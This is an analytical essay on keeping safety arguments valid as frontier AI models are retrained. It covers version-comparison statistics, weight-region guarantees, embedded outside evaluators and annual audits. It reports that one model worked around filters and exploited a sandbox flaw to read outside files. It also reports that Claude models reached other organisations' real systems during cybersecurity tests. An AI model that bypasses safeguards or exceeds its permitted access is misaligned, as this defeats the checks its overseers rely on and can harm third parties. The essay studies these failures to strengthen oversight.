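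This design is promising for filters, but the daily update in the example also changes the assistant's weights, so a patch for one attack could have side effects elsewhere. The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000 who follow a particular route to harm, and it depends on the assistant behaving the same way in the tests as in use.

Engineers can keep every version of a prompt and restore an old one in seconds, as they can with ordinary software, but a prompt's effect depends on the model's weights. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that assessors can't judge a model's safety separately from its prompts, tools and users' workflows. Adding one sentence to a prompt can have effects that are as hard to list in advance as those of a small training change.

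A more serious difficulty is that the model can actively defeat the components around it. A lane-keeping feature may delay a radar reading by accident, but it doesn't search for a way to do so. Mythos 5.1 worked around filters to finish users' tasks, and during external testing it exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. The same sandbox might have held a weaker model. New weights can therefore invalidate old evidence about an unchanged barrier, so developers have to retest every important barrier with each new model.

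### A safety case that changes with the model

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, then proposed four reusable patterns for AI systems. Their "continuous-evolution" pattern is for systems that change through retraining, new data or new tools. The top claim names the update: system X remains acceptably safe after update U. Four kinds of support go with it:

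- The developer followed a formal procedure for making the change and, if necessary, reversing it.
- On safety benchmarks, the new version is not statistically significantly worse than the previous one or a suitable alternative.
- Live safety indicators stay within limits that the developer announced in advance.
- Records show that someone checked and approved the revised safety case.

For Mythos 5.1, one live indicator could be the share of completions in which the model works around a permission check. If that share rose above the agreed limit, the related claim would be in doubt, much as a failed analysis turns a claim red in CLARISSA. The company could then restore the earlier version. Each piece of evidence has a date and a link to the version it came from, so that a test of version 5 isn't mistaken for a test of version 5.1.

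The rule for comparing versions is too weak as Lee and colleagues state it. Suppose the old version does something dangerous in 5 of 500 tests and the new one in 10 of 500. The rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, but the difference is well short of statistical significance, so the update would pass. Running fewer tests would make it even easier for an update to pass.

Their pattern for comparing an AI system with existing practice has a better rule, which requires the developer to show with a stated level of confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a fixed margin. For a margin of 0.5 percentage points and 95% confidence, a developer who saw dangerous behaviour in 1% of tests of both versions would need roughly 2,100 tests of each. This rule still allows a slow decline if each version is compared only with the previous one. Ten updates that each added 0.4 percentage points could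 raise the rate from 1% to 5%. Also comparing every version with a fixed limit would prevent this.

The sandbox results show why a fixed limit matters. Mythos 5.2 is far better than Mythos 5, but its 3.1% rate is still about one scenario in 32, and comparing the two models can't establish whether that rate is acceptable.

Lee and colleagues' case study covered a government system for evaluating suppliers' bids for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, with the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. On 200 synthetic cases, the pair with the AI reviewer had an inconsistency rate of 2.8%, against 3.0% for two people, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system. If these rates are shares of cases, the difference is less than half a case. Agreement with a person also doesn't show that a score is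 correct, as Lee and colleagues recognise when they say that no definitive scores exist.

The study applied the pattern for comparison with existing practice. It didn't update the model, so it didn't test the continuous-evolution pattern, its live indicators or a rollback. The same government could test these with fairly little effort by repeating the 200 cases whenever its provider replaced the model. A frontier developer would have a much larger job. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it would have to handle very large amounts of operational data without common standards or reliable tools for revising the argument automatically.

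### Model updates with a mathematical guarantee

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to remove the need for a comparison after each update. They look for a region of possible weights in which a model is certain to keep a measured property, then confine all later training to this region.

For example, suppose a model has one weight and brakes when that weight times a sensor reading is at least 1. Pedestrians give a reading of 1.25 and traffic cones give 0.8. With any weight from 0.8 to 1.2, the model brakes for pedestrians and ignores cones. If new training produces a weight of 1.4, the method moves it back to 1.2. The developer then knows, without retesting, that the model still handles both objects correctly, whatever data or training method produced the 1.4.

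For a real network, the condition is that every set of weights θ′ in the region T satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, φ measures the error, E is the average over the relevant kind of data, and δ is the largest acceptable average error. A program searches for a large region of weights that meets the condition. It checks a region by calculating the range of values each part of the network could produce with weights from that region. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

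The average comes from a finite sample, so the method adds a safety margin. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is

√(ln 20 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.012.

To guarantee an accuracy of 90%, the developer must therefore show a worst-case accuracy of about 91.2% on the sample.

In principle φ could measure any property with a bounded score, but in the experiments it always measured accuracy on an earlier task. The networks were small, or the researchers changed only a small part of them. One network, which classified handwritten digits, had two convolutional layers and a final dense layer. In a larger image classifier, only the last layer changed after the first task. In the experiments with language models, the researchers froze the models and trained a single layer on top of their output to classify hate speech or the sentiment of a review. These experiments don't show that anyone can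 update a language model's own weights under such a guarantee.

Scaling up will be hard because the calculated ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers may be almost unable to change. Even in the small network, maintaining safety could severely limit learning. In one experiment with digits, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the new task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the new task to choose a better region, but developers often won't have such data in advance.

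The method looks more useful for filters than for frontier models. A company could frequently update a filter such as a hate-speech classifier while guaranteeing its accuracy on known material. Like the predetermined plans for medical devices that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention, the guarantee sets the limits of a change before anyone makes it. But it covers only average accuracy on data like the original sample. Attackers deliberately look for inputs unlike that sample, so the red team would still need to test the filter.

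### Embedded evaluators and annual audits

The nearest equivalent in frontier AI to the sprint audits at QUMAS began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with each organization working within an agreed scope.

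These evaluators are more independent than QUMAS's auditors, who worked for the company, and they can examine the model's behaviour as well as the procedure. But QUMAS's quality staff could refuse to approve a release while any issue was open. The AI companies' announcements concern access and publication, and neither gives the evaluators the power to stop a release.

A safety assessor can keep a report confidential and still have influence, because the company needs the certificate. An embedded evaluator that can't withhold a certificate depends much more on what the public and regulators can read, so limits on publication matter. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.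 In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning.

Outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluators write anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2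 million that were flagged, and found no further cases as serious as these. The use of a Claude model to review the conduct of Claude models is another good reason to involve outsiders.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in an American state. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release almost five versions of Fable between audits. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimates that AI research and development at Anthropic has become about 1.9 times as fast, so the versions of 2028 may come more often or differ more from each other.

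An annual auditor can't approve each version before release, so a bad model could stay in use for months before the next audit. The audit is closer to the process approval in UN Regulation 156, but the UN rule also requires a company to apply for approval before certain releases, which an annual audit by itself doesn't. Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap if they examined each version before its release and could publish their findings in time.

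### Reusing the previous version's argument

Anthropic's safety documents already somewhat resemble incremental certification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument from numbered claims and supporting claims, as a safety case does. For a new model, the company writes a shorter account of what has changed. According to its contents list, the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has one section on how the model affects the latest risk report and another on updates to the evidence. The April report on Mythos Preview included observations that could change its assessment, which serve much the same purpose as the defeaters in CLARISSA.

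People who believe the methods transfer can reasonably cite this as evidence. A developer can name each version, state the claims made about it, announce limits in advance, keep the records together and release in stages without understanding every weight. These habits would help even if the science of neural networks made no progress.

The opposing argument is about what a developer may leave out of the shorter account. Incremental certification saves work because engineers have a reason to think that a change leaves most of the system unaffected. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a different kind of reason. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated a very low alignment risk, and it showed no new alignment problems. This is a fairly good argument for a model that is weaker than one already in use, but a developer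 can't use it for the most capable model, where the risk is greatest.

The August report claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger, which would make that experience a poor guide. An argument that builds on its previous version can also repeat that version's mistakes. By November Anthropic was rating the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as low. This was a worse rating than Fable 5 had received in June, although Mythos 5.2 did much better in the sandbox test. If the company now doubts its original rating for Fable 5, it should also reopen the argument for Opus 5.

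The sceptics therefore have the better case on the weights at present. A developer should treat each newly trained model as a new product and repeat the whole evaluation. This is feasible at ten-week intervals because computers can run many of the tests, but it gives up the saving that incremental certification is meant to provide.

The same excuse does not apply to the surrounding system. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, accepts that people will never fully understand AI systems that act on their own, and proposes that organisations record their assumptions and measure "invalidation latency", which in practice would mean how long an organisation keeps relying on an assumption after it has become false. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened because someone had misconfigured a test environment and connected it to the internet, while the instructions to Claude described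 a simulation without internet access. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it about seven months later, in August, having released Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the meantime. Finding this fault didn't require understanding the weights. A pipeline could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment before each run, and stopped the run if it succeeded.
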